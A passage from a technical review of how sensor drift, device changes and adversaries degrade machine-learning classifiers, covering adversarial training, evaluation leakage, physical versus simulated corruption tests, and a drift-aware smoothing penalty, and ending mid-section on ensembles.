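Bird recordings provide the best evidence that adversarial training can help with real changes of device and surroundings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on continuous recordings from seven places, made with different equipment and with much more background noise. The score was average precision across species, with a maximum of 1. Adversarial training raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and to 0.42 for the other. The largest gain was on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, where the second network rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The dataset that was already easiest showed practically no gain.

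Gains tended to be larger where the recordings differed more from the training data, but seven datasets are too few to establish this. The method also altered the network's weights during training, and Heinrich and colleagues did not test that part separately. The networks remained easy to attack. At half the budget used in training, the stronger kind of attack left every network with less than 1% of its performance. Resistance to attacks of that size therefore does not explain the gains on new recordings, and adversarial training may instead have acted mainly as a demanding form of data augmentation.

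A test on traffic signs separates the effect of searching for the worst case from the effect of the type of change considered. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial training, which changes each pixel independently within a limit, with methods based on a learned weather model like Robey's. Some of the weather-based methods drew a random example of bad weather from the model, and others searched for the most harmful one.

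| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Worst change to each pixel | 54.0% |
| Random weather, up to heavy | 59.2% |
| Worst weather, up to heavy | 62.8% |
| Random weather, up to mild | 66.1% |
| Worst weather, up to mild | 70.2% |

Pixel-by-pixel protection did worse than no protection. Protection against worst-case weather did better than protection against random weather, so searching for a worst case can help, but the search has to cover changes that resemble the real ones. In the heaviest snow, the two kinds of weather protection did equally well, at about 76%, and random examples need much less computation.

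In heavy rain, classifiers trained on mild weather did better than those trained on heavy weather, but in snow the reverse was true. A larger budget is therefore not always safer, even when the model of the change is realistic. The worst-case searches improved on adversarial training by 9 to 16 points in heavy rain, which is also less than the 20–30 points that Robey reports for the most favourable tasks.

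Worst-case protection has done better against simulated sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues compared seven methods of making forecasts more robust, using air-quality, wind-turbine, transformer and road-traffic data. Adversarial training was one of the two best methods where the main damage came from drift, weakened signals, noise and spikes, even though it received no description of the faults. The other trains on random changes, so part of the benefit may come from training on altered data of any kind.

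On the road-traffic data, missing and stuck readings caused most of the loss in accuracy, and training on simulated faults worked best. A missing reading is a large change to a few features, which a small perturbation budget does not cover. Windmann and colleagues deliberately used different types of fault in training and testing, which made the test harder for training on simulated faults. An engineer who knows which faults to expect could probably get better results. The study covers forecasting, so the ranking of methods could differ for classifiers.

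### The case for worst-case protection

A worst-case guarantee requires no model of the drift. In the two-class example, the limit of 30.9% holds for every change that moves each reading by at most 0.5. The change could be an offset, a weaker gain, a different error in each device, or an unforeseen combination of these. A test under simulated drift gives the error only for the drift that was simulated.

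This matters most for a new device and for changes unlike those already recorded. Protection built around the directions common to the earlier gas batches would not have covered all of the movement in batch 9, but protection against movement in any direction, up to a large enough length, would have.

The guarantee must be proved, though. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact worst case. For a neural network, adversarial training provides no proof, and a failed attack shows only that one search method found no damaging change. Moayeri and colleagues describe attacks and defences as a cat-and-mouse game in which the attacker usually has the advantage. Certified defences avoid this by proving a limit on the harm an attack can do.

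A correct worst-case limit on error can still be too weak to use when there are many features. Suppose that each of the 128 features drifts up or down by 0.2 standard deviations, in a direction unrelated to the classifier's weights. The typical effect on the score is 0.2, and the error rises from 15.9% to about 16.3%. But the drift has a total length of 2.26, and a worst-case change of that length could raise the error to 89.7%, so a guarantee covering all such changes cannot set a limit below 89.7%.

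An engineer can check whether worst-case protection fits the drift before adopting it. The first step is to measure how far the readings of a reference sample have moved since training, which determines the budget the guarantee would need. The second step is to run the old and new readings through the classifier and compare the scores. If the readings have moved a long way but the score has barely changed, protecting against every movement of that length will be far too cautious. If the score has changed almost as much as the worst movement of that length could change it, the drift is in a harmful direction, and the next step is to check whether a correction can remove it. Worst-case protection is most attractive for movements that fit within a practical budget and that nobody can measure or correct in time.

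### Opponents who respond to the classifier

Some drift comes from people who want the classifier to fail. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it from other drift in three ways: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use, and the change is meant to make that classifier perform worse.

They describe how an attacker can do this without seeing inside the classifier. The attacker starts from one example, submits variations at increasing distances from it, and notes which ones the classifier accepts as legitimate. The attacker then blends the accepted examples and varies them slightly to produce many new attacks. A different classifier would accept different examples, so the same attacker would produce a different drift.

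In the two-class example, if the upper class is malicious and the attacker has a budget of 0.5, the attacker needs to alter only the malicious readings between 0 and 0.5, which are 7.5% of all readings, by moving them just below the threshold. The error on the upper class rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, and the average error rises to 23.4%. The average reading falls by only 0.02, whereas a shared offset that caused the same average error would move it by about 0.84, some 40 times as far. Monitoring the average reading would therefore easily detect the ageing sensor but almost certainly miss the attack.

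Subtracting a thermometer's offset does not cause it to drift further, but an attacker can also react to a correction. If an engineer lowers the classifier's threshold to catch the altered cases, the attacker can probe it again and alter the cases further. Engineers therefore have to repeat the recovery, and Sethi and Kantardzic argue that research had concentrated too much on delaying the first successful attack.

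They even see a danger in making evasion as hard as possible, and would accept slightly easier evasion to keep attacks detectable and repairable. If attackers learn to imitate legitimate cases perfectly, the two classes overlap on every available feature and retraining cannot separate them. In their experiments, a system designed on this principle detected drift caused by attacks while using labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

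Attackers can also target sensor readings. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes an attacker who controls some of the sensors in an industrial plant and alters their readings a little at a time. Each step is too small to raise an alarm, and the system records the false readings as normal. If the system retrains on recent data, it gradually learns to accept them. Software that subtracts any slow change in the average would have the same weakness. The measures that work best against an ageing sensor can therefore help an attacker, unless they rely on a reference measurement that the attacker cannot reach.

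Worst-case models fit drift caused by an attacker much better than they fit sensor ageing. The fit is still imperfect because a real attacker has limited access and may not respect a limit on the size of each change. Someone who fully controls a sensor can report any value within its range, so a limit on the number of corrupted sensors is more realistic there than a limit on how far each reading moves.

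### Jamming

Jamming, the deliberate blocking of a radio signal, is a borderline case because the person responsible wants the system to fail but may know nothing about the classifier. A jammer that transmits noise all day affects every class alike and changes the readings in the same way whichever classifier receives them. Apart from the motive, this is intermittent interference or permanent data loss, and an engineer can model it from measured loss rates and burst lengths.

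This changes if the jammer can choose when to jam or which readings to block. In the motor alarm example, 2.3% of motors are overheated. If interference removes 5% of readings at random, it hides 5% of the overheated motors. A jammer who could tell which motors were overheated could hide all of them by blocking only 2.3% of readings. The alarm would then never sound, even though the loss rate would be lower than under ordinary interference.

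A jammer who can tell whether the alarm sounds could learn by trial and error which sensors to block, much as Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker probes a classifier. Worst-case feature removal is the natural model for this threat. Because sensors that share a frequency band fail together, the budget should limit the number of blocked bands instead of the number of removed features. If nobody outside can observe the classifier's output or time the interference to events, measured interference is a better guide than the worst case.

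## Testing the classifier under realistic drift

Once engineers know which changes to expect, they need to measure how those changes affect the classifier. The most common test, a random split of one set of recordings into training and test data, cannot measure this because both parts contain the same devices, people and months. On the three-year gas record, classifiers performed far better on a random split than on later batches.

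A random split leaves out drift and can also inflate the score through leakage, where the training data contain information about the test cases that the classifier would not have once deployed.

### Near-duplicate windows

A classifier of movement or vibration usually takes a window of successive readings as one case. If each window contains L readings and a new window starts every s readings, neighbouring windows share this fraction of their readings:

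overlap = (L − s) / L

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to locate a smartphone in a mine. Their main setting uses a window length of L = 700 samples and a step of s = 1 sample. Each window lasts 14 seconds and the next begins 0.02 seconds later, so consecutive windows overlap by 699/700, or 99.86%. If a random split puts 20% of the windows in the test set, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A classifier could then score well by memorising its training windows, which would not help it on a new walk through the mine.

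Increasing the step s from 2 to 20, with the other settings unchanged, lowered precision under a random split by a median of 0.042. Increasing s from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Larger steps also produce fewer training windows, so leakage may not explain the whole loss.

Splitting the raw signal before cutting it into windows removes the near-duplicates that arise when training and test windows share readings. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) divides the signal into separate chunks, randomly assigns each chunk to training, validation or testing, and then cuts windows within each chunk. However, a test chunk can still lie between training chunks recorded moments before and after it, when the sensor was in almost the same state, so this method does not test for drift.

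Training on earlier data and testing on later data tests for drift, but it can also leak information from the test data. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, warns of windows that cross the boundary between the two periods, rescaling that uses the whole record, and thresholds tuned on the test data. Rescaling can also hide the drift. For example, subtracting the test period's average from a thermometer's readings removes a 3-degree offset before the readings reach the classifier. A deployed system that kept its original scaling would receive the full offset.

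### Shared people and devices

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for comparing time-series classifiers. In 41 of them, the test data were not independent of the training data. Seventeen of these contained exact copies, and in one, 37% of the test recordings also appeared in the training set. In the other 24, the division of people or other sources between the training and test sets did not suit the task. For example, one dataset tests whether a classifier can recognise hand grips, but all five people appear in both sets. Another 65 datasets had too little published information to check.

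The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on how people will use the classifier. A classifier that has to recognise the grips of new users needs test data from people who are not in the training set, while one that identifies known users needs new recordings of those same users.

Even when the test people are new, their windows are not independent evidence. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers and measured how often a standard test at the 5% level found a false difference. The rate was 5.4% when windows did not overlap and 16.9% when they overlapped by 75%. It was 72.4% for claims about new people in simulations where people differed from one another. Counting each person once reduced that rate to 5.5%.

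Suppose a classifier averages 90% accuracy over 20 people, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, and each person contributes 1,000 windows. The standard error of the average is 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. Treating the 20,000 windows as independent would give about 0.2 points and make the result look ten times as precise as it is.

Overlapping windows add some information. In recordings of 22 and 51 people, Shi and colleagues found that increasing the overlap from 0 to 75% produced almost four times as many test windows but less than twice as much information for comparing two classifiers.

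### When the order of recording reveals the label

A sensor's drift can reveal when someone made a recording. If each class has its own recording period, the drift also reveals the class.

*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) reports this flaw in a wind-tunnel dataset, separate from the three-year record. The wind-tunnel dataset contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made with 72 sensors over 16 months. The operators recorded the gases in batches, often several weeks apart, and never alternated gases from one recording to the next.

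Each recording began 20 seconds before the gas was released. The researchers trained and tested a support vector machine on only the first tenth of a second, when no gas was present, using a random split. It identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The usual remedy is to subtract each sensor's initial reading. With this correction, accuracy at the start of the recording fell to chance, but five seconds later, before the gas was released, it was clearly above chance again. Subtraction removes the offset at the start of a recording but not any drift during it, and the pattern of that drift also differed between batches.

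Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases recorded close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most and used a less affected part of the tunnel. After subtraction, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33.3% until the gas release and then rose to slightly above 60%, compared with almost 100% on the full dataset. Some of this difference may be because the sensors probably received less gas in their new position.

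Dennler and colleagues identified 17 publications that had used the flawed dataset to test gas classification. *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2023) re-examined one of the algorithms and found that it could "recognise" toluene five seconds before any gas entered the tunnel.

How much drift inflates accuracy depends on the experiment. In some studies of brain signals, participants see all the pictures of one class in a single block, while the signals drift slowly. Researchers can measure the inflation by showing pictures in random order and giving every picture in a block the same false label, so that any accuracy above chance must come from timing. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), which defends the block design, reports that timing inflated accuracy by less than 10%,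 while critics had found about 50%.

A test that splits each class by time can still overstate a classifier's performance. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) trained a detector on the first 75% of each class's windows and tested it on the rest. Because each class had its own recording session, the detector could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. The paper therefore treats its scores on that dataset as an upper bound.

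The best prevention is to record the classes in random order. If this is impractical, Dennler and colleagues recommend recording each class in several batches, so that the training and test data can come from different periods. They also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals.

### Two mines and 34 months

In a mine study, Platte and colleagues measured how much a random split can overstate performance. Their classifiers recognised places from the slight distortions that ore and other minerals cause in the Earth's magnetic field. This is hard because the distortions are about as small as the errors of a phone's magnetic sensor.

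Two people walked the galleries of a historic silver mine carrying three phones in a bracket. The classifier chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a stretch of gallery about 25 metres long with a walking direction. The researchers trained 112 configurations (sets of features and training settings) under each of three data splits. Thirty-four months later, they tested the unchanged classifiers on new recordings.

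The score is macro precision, the share of correct predictions for each predicted class, averaged over all classes.

| Stage | What is new in the test data | Median precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.992 |
| New device | The phone | 0.797 |
| New person | The person and the phone | 0.532 |
| 34 months later | The person, a newer model of phone and the date | 0.343 |

The last figure covers only the 42 classes that were still accessible, so it is not directly comparable with the others. It comes from classifiers trained with the new-person split. Classifiers trained with a random split did almost as well after 34 months, with a median of 0.333. Holding out a person gave a far better forecast of later performance but hardly improved the classifier.

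The pattern was the same at a second mine, which once produced uranium. The best configuration scored 0.999 on the random split, 0.826 with a new device and 0.611 with a new person.

The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to choose. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the new-device ranking and 0.30 with the new-person ranking, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. Even this weak agreement came from 16 configurations that used only the strength of the magnetic field and failed at every stage. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those that ranked higher on the random split tended to rank lower in the harder tests. The new-device and new-person rankings agreed much better with each other, with a correlation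 of 0.82 after removing the same 16 configurations.

One reason is that some features helped only on the random split. In the uranium mine, adding the phone's orientation to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 with a new device and 0.174 with a new person. The orientation probably helped identify a particular walk or a person's way of holding the phone, neither of which reveals the location in a new recording.

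### Why the later score fell

Classifiers that used the three components of the field had a median precision of 0.656 in the original new-person test. After 34 months it was 0.187, averaged over all 95 classes, a loss of 47.0 percentage points. Platte and colleagues divided this loss into three parts.

| Part of the loss | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| 53 classes were no longer accessible and scored zero | 23.5 |
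| Confusion with a neighbouring stretch of gallery | 21.4 |
| Remainder | 2.1 |

The first part is purely arithmetical. Precision on the 42 remaining classes was 0.422, and multiplying this by 42/95 gives 0.187.

The second part allows for uncertain boundaries. The original markers had gone, so the researchers reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. A correct prediction near a boundary could therefore count as wrong. Accepting the neighbouring stretch as correct raised precision to 0.636, but this is too generous because some wrong predictions would fall in a neighbouring stretch by chance. Slightly under 28% of the wrong predictions did, compared with 14% expected from random guessing.

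The researchers therefore conclude only that changes in the magnetic patterns account for a loss of at most 23.4 points, the difference between 0.656 and 0.422. Even this limit could be too low, because 53 classes were missing from the new recordings. That gave the classifier fewer chances to mistake another place for one of the remaining 42, which raises precision. The 23.4 points also include any effect of the newer phone.

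Precision on the remaining classes ignores predictions of classes that are no longer there, so it can miss another failure. One set of features had a median precision of 0.355, slightly better than two alternatives at 0.340 and 0.339. But the classifier using it assigned 41% of windows to inaccessible places, and 23% of its predictions were correct, compared with 31% for each alternative.

### Judging a classifier by its weakest trainings

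Training a neural network involves chance, so the same settings and data can produce a good classifier or a useless one. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times, and in 34 of these runs the classifier assigned the same class to every window. The average precision was still 0.325, about 31 times the chance level of 1/95, so a statistical test of the average was reassuring. The 5% quantile, the value below which the weakest 5% of runs fall, was 0.0003, far below chance.

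Their decision rule therefore uses that quantile. They would deploy a configuration only if

5% quantile of precision > k / K

where K is the number of classes present, 1/K is the chance level and k is a safety factor, which they set to 5 or 10. When some classes have disappeared, the share of predictions naming them must also stay below 27.9% in at least 95% of runs. This is half the share that random guessing would produce.

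The rule requires at least 59 runs for the researchers to be 95% confident that the true 5% quantile is no lower than the worst result. The probability that all n runs lie above that quantile is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The researchers estimate that 59 runs would take 22 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 3,237 hours for the whole study.

The configurations tested against the rule passed at every stage, even with k = 10. After 34 months, the quantile for the main candidate was 0.392 and the threshold was 10/42, or 0.238. A classifier that passes is much better than guessing but may still be too inaccurate to use. At a precision of 0.392, roughly six in ten reported locations are wrong, which could be dangerous in a rescue. The rule also fails when there are few classes. With two classes, chance is 0.5 and five times chance is 2.5, but precision cannot exceed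 1. A minimum based on how serious each kind of mistake is would work for any number of classes.

The study has other limits:

- Only two people took part in each mine, and the later test consisted of two walks. In the uranium mine, each person always carried the same phones, so the effects of device and person are hard to separate.
- The repeated runs all used the same data, so their spread reflects only chance in training. Resampling the 42 remaining classes gave a range of 0.33 to 0.48 for the main candidate, much wider than the spread between its runs.
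- Some records are incomplete. In the uranium mine, one configuration scored 0.825 in a single run, but its 78 repeated runs had a median of 0.648. The researchers could not tell whether chance or an unrecorded change in the test caused the gap.

### Simulated corruption and physical change

Waiting 34 months for test data is rarely practical, so engineers often add noise or blur to existing recordings, or change their brightness. Whether this works depends on how closely these edits match what happens in the sensor.

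A photograph taken in dim light is noisier than a bright one darkened to match it in software. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons, the count varies randomly by about √10,000 = 100, or 1%. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons, and the count varies by about 10%. Dividing the original value by 100 in software makes the picture equally dark but leaves the noise at 1%, so the simulated photograph contains more information than the real one.

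In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES, a dataset of physical changes in lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, turning the lamps on or off and varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The neural network ResNet-50 was 86.3% accurate on the original pictures, but it averaged 50.2% across the manual settings in the test set and 32.2% with automatic exposure. Its accuracy was 80.1% with the best manual setting, so the camera settings caused much of the loss.

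The researchers also fine-tuned ResNet-50 with different kinds of altered images and tested each version on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of common corruptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Changes used in further training | Original pictures | Simulated corruption (ImageNet-C) | Physical change (ImageNet-ES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
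| The same, with simple and advanced simulated changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| The same as the first row, with real photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training on the simulated changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not help on the real photographs. An engineer who tested only with simulated corruption would have wrongly expected an improvement. Training on real photographs did help, but they came from the same room, screen and camera as the test photographs, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

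Unlike most objects, a screen emits its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. It contains 192,000 photographs of subjects that do not emit light, taken under six lighting conditions. They also retested the earlier photographs and got nearly the same results. Two of the networks below differ from plain ResNet-50 in more than one way. The improved ResNet-50 was trained with both more data and simulated changes, and DINOv2-g is much larger and was trained on a different collection of pictures.

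| Classifier | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, average manual setting | Diverse, automatic exposure | Diverse, average manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| Improved ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of 12 classifiers | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

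On average, automatic exposure did worse than the manual settings on the screen photographs but better on the diverse ones. An engineer who tested only on the screen photographs could have abandoned automatic exposure where it was the better choice. Even physical tests can mislead if the scenes differ too much from those in deployment.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether software could make up for a poorly exposed photograph. Adding variations in hue, saturation and brightness to seven methods that adapt a classifier to each new picture lowered the accuracy of all seven on ImageNet-ES, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. The paper's own method, which chooses among real photographs taken at different settings, reached 87.9%, compared with at most 58.2% for the other methods on automatic exposures. However, it had 27 photographs of each scene to choose from, while the others had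 one.

### Choosing simulated corruptions

Simulated corruption is more useful for comparing classifiers than for predicting their accuracy. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how well classifiers that label every pixel of a street scene performed under simulated corruption and in real bad weather or darkness. The correlation was 0.759 when they averaged over all the simulated corruptions. It was 0.867 between simulated and real snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between simulated brightness and real night, which is unsurprising for night because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

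The choice of corruptions also matters. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) groups 40 simulated corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also helps with the other, and those with similar patterns of overlap with the other corruptions are placed in the same category.

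The researchers then picked sets of corruptions at random and measured how well each set predicted the accuracy that 21 classifiers lost on five collections of naturally different pictures, such as sketches and objects seen from unusual angles.

| Categories in the set | Corruptions per category | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.716 |
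| 6 | 2 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.748 |

The first three rows all use six corruptions, so the improvement comes from covering more categories. Adding corruptions to every category helped a little more. Sets that gave some categories many more corruptions than others did worse, and the least balanced had a correlation of 0.680. The established benchmarks ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had average correlations of 0.65–0.70.

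These differences are small for a sample of 21 classifiers, where a correlation of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1. The established benchmarks were the better predictors for one of the five collections, which consisted of new photographs gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet. Even a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation between classifiers. Taori and colleagues also found that resistance to worst-case attacks did not reliably predict performance under natural shifts.

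How accurately a simulation reproduces a sensor fault depends on where the fault occurs. Adding 3 degrees to a recorded temperature exactly reproduces an offset in the electronics, provided the reading does not reach the sensor's limit. Multiplying a gas sensor's readings by 0.9 simulates contamination less accurately, because contamination can also slow the sensor's response and affect some gases more than others. A test set should cover every kind of fault the engineer expects, at sizes measured in the field, and should include combinations of faults, as Attarha and Förster advise.

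The test should also include at least one physical check. An engineer can mount a worn thermometer beside a new one, record the same motors with both, and compare the alarm's accuracy on the two sets of readings. If the worn thermometer causes many more mistakes than its simulated version, the simulation is missing something important.

### An order for the tests

The first four steps below cost little, and a failure in any of them can invalidate every later score.

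| Step | Mistake to look for | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State which devices and people the classifier will serve, and for how long without an update | The test holds out the wrong thing | The claim concerns new users, but every test user also appears in the training data |
| 2. Run the classification on readings from before the event of interest | Each class has its own recording period | Accuracy is above chance before there is anything to detect |
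| 3. Divide the recordings by device, person or date, and only then cut them into windows | Near-duplicates appear in both parts | The score falls sharply when windows overlap less, even with equally many training windows |
| 4. Set the scaling, features and thresholds from the training data alone | Test data influence the classifier | Deleting the test data changes the trained classifier or its threshold |
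| 5. Test on a random split, then on new devices, new people and a later period | The engineer chooses a classifier by its random-split score | The winner on the random split ranks low in the other tests |
| 6. In the later period, count the classes still present and the predictions of absent ones | A change in the classes passes for sensor drift | Many classes score exactly zero, or predictions name classes that no longer occur |
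| 7. Repeat the training at least 59 times and examine the weakest 5% of runs | An average or one lucky run hides failures | The scores form two groups, with the average between them |
| 8. Calculate the margin of error from the number of people or devices | Windows count as separate evidence | The margin shrinks when windows overlap more, without any new recordings |
| 9. Apply simulated faults singly and together, and compare at least one with a real fault | The simulation leaves out a physical effect | The real fault lowers accuracy much more than the simulated one |
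| 10. Test once on a final set of recordings, after making every choice | Repeated testing has tuned the classifier to the earlier test data | The score drops on the final set, although its devices, people and conditions resemble those of the earlier tests |

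## Training for the expected drift and monitoring it in use

When a classifier does badly in a realistic drift test, engineers can train it to be less sensitive to the expected changes. After deployment, they can also correct the sensor readings, update the classifier, and monitor both for further drift.

### A bound on fluctuations in risk

A frozen classifier's output changes only when the data move in directions the output is sensitive to. For example, if the score is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, a drift of 1 unit a month in x₁ changes the score by 3 a month, while the same drift in x₂ changes it by only 0.1 a month.

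In May 2026, Landers turned this idea into a limit on how much the risk can fluctuate, called the Jacobian-velocity bound:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)·Ẋ_t‖² dt

Here r(t) is the risk, or average loss, at time t, and Var(r) is its variance over a deployment of length T. The Jacobian J lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each feature, and Ẋ_t is the speed and direction in which the features are moving. Their product is the rate at which drift changes the output. The constant β limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes.

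The proof has two steps. A risk that varies must have a rate of change, r′, and an old inequality gives

Var(r) ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ r′(t)² dt

If the risk rises steadily by 0.1, the variance is 0.00083 and this limit is 0.00101, so the first step loosens the bound only slightly in this case. The second step replaces r′ with β times the speed of the output, which can make the bound much looser.

The bound assumes that the features move continuously, so it does not cover the jump that occurs when someone replaces a sensor. It also assumes that the expected loss changes smoothly along the path and never faster than β times the output. P(Y|X) must also stay constant over time, but an ageing sensor usually changes it.

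The proof does not always need the last assumption. If each motor keeps its true label while its thermometer reading drifts, the loss on that motor changes only because the classifier's output changes, so the same proof works even though P(Y|X) is changing. The bound held in Landers's first simulation, which has this form.

Under true covariate shift there is a further complication. A classifier whose output never changes can still become less accurate if the data move to a region where its answer is more often wrong. Landers adds a remainder q_t for this part of the change in risk:

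Var(r) ≤ (2β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)·Ẋ_t‖² dt + (2T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E[q_t²] dt

Making the classifier less sensitive shrinks the first term but not necessarily the second. Landers tested this with one feature that moved from 0 to 2. When the label's probability did not depend on the feature, reducing sensitivity lowered the variance of the risk from 0.0092 to almost zero. When it depended strongly on the feature, the variance was 0.0055 despite the low sensitivity. In all 400 runs in which the probability varied, the bound failed without the remainder and held with it.

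### Smoothing along the drift of the gas sensors

The bound suggests a way to train a classifier. To the usual training loss, Landers adds two penalties on sensitivity:

λ₁ E‖J·V‖² + λ₂ E‖J·V⊥‖²

V contains the drift directions estimated from past records, and V⊥ contains all directions perpendicular to them. Setting λ₂ to zero smooths the classifier only along the expected drift, while setting λ₁ = λ₂ smooths it equally in all directions.

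In the main experiment, Landers trained neural networks to recognise five gases on batches 1–2 of the three-year gas record, chose the penalties on batches 3–5 and tested the frozen networks on batches 6–10. The table gives averages over ten trainings. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct gas. The fluctuation is the variance of that loss between batches.

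| Training | λ₁ (drift) | λ₂ (other) | Loss | Fluctuation | Loss on last batch | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 2.151 | 0.646 | 3.010 | 57.6 |
| Smooth along drift only | 1 | 0 | 1.244 | 0.340 | 1.950 | 68.0 |
| Equally smooth in all directions | 1 | 1 | 1.267 | 0.021 | 1.139 | 50.3 |
| Mixture chosen for low loss | 3 | 0.003 | 0.987 | 0.179 | 1.493 | 66.0 |
| Mixture chosen for steadiness | 10 | 0.3 | 0.968 | 0.043 | 1.085 | 60.0 |

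Equal smoothing gave the steadiest loss but the lowest accuracy, lower even than standard training. It flattens the network's response to drift and to the differences between gases. The bound cannot prevent this because it limits how much the risk fluctuates, not how high it is. For example, a classifier that ignored its inputs would have a constant risk even though it could not tell the gases apart.

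Loss and accuracy also rank the methods differently. A network that gave every gas a probability of 20% would have a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. Standard training had a higher loss than that even though it identified the right gas 57.6% of the time, so many of its mistakes must have been very confident. Smoothing along the drift alone gave the best accuracy, but its loss on the last batch was also above 1.61. Either mixture would be a better choice for an alarm that relies on the stated probabilities.

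Both mixtures were much less accurate on acetaldehyde than on average. The low-loss mixture recognised only 7.3% of acetaldehyde samples, compared with an average of about 81% for the other four gases. The steadier mixture recognised 37.2% of acetaldehyde samples, but its average for the other gases was lower, at about 66%.

The choice of directions mattered. Smoothing along four random directions gave an average loss of 2.117 and an accuracy of 57.4%, almost the same as standard training. Smoothing along one estimated direction did not help either, with a loss of 2.158, but two estimated directions lowered the loss to 1.452 and four lowered it to 1.244.

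Evidence from other data is weaker. On the Air Quality record, using directions estimated before deployment lowered the mean squared error only from 0.449 to 0.445, while equal smoothing lowered it to 0.415. On electricity-consumption data from Tetouan in Morocco, random directions worked about as well as estimated ones. In a simulation, a 20° error in the drift direction raised the fluctuation by 39%, and using a perpendicular direction raised it about thirtyfold. Equal smoothing, like adversarial training, needs no forecast of the drift direction, which is its main advantage when past records are poor.

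### Recalibration and ensembles

Smoothing leaves the sensor's error in place, whereas recalibration removes it. If a sensor reads x₁ and x₂ at known true values z₁ and z₂, the engineer can calculate

g = (x₂ − x₁)/(z₂ − z₁), b = x₁ − g·z₁

and replace every later reading x with (x − b)/g. A thermometer that reads 41 at 40 °C and 77 at 80 °C has a gain of 0.9 and an offset of 5. The classifier can then stay as it is.

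The reference values should span the range that matters. Suppose the engineer calibrates at 20 and 30 °C, with errors of 0.2 °C in opposite directions. The line through those points is wrong by 2.2 °C at 80 °C, the motor alarm's threshold.

A gas array is harder to recalibrate because its sensors can also lose selectivity, meaning their relative responses to different gases change, and no single gain and offset corrects this. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) explains that with a frozen classifier, engineers have to collect labelled exposures from each unit, retrain elsewhere and install the new version. It proposes a chip that updates its stored pattern for each gas from a few reference exposures, which would reduce downtime and calibration gas use.

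An ensemble reuses older classifiers instead of discarding them. After T labelled batches, it combines one classifier from each:

h(x) = β₁f₁(x) + … + β_T f_T(x)

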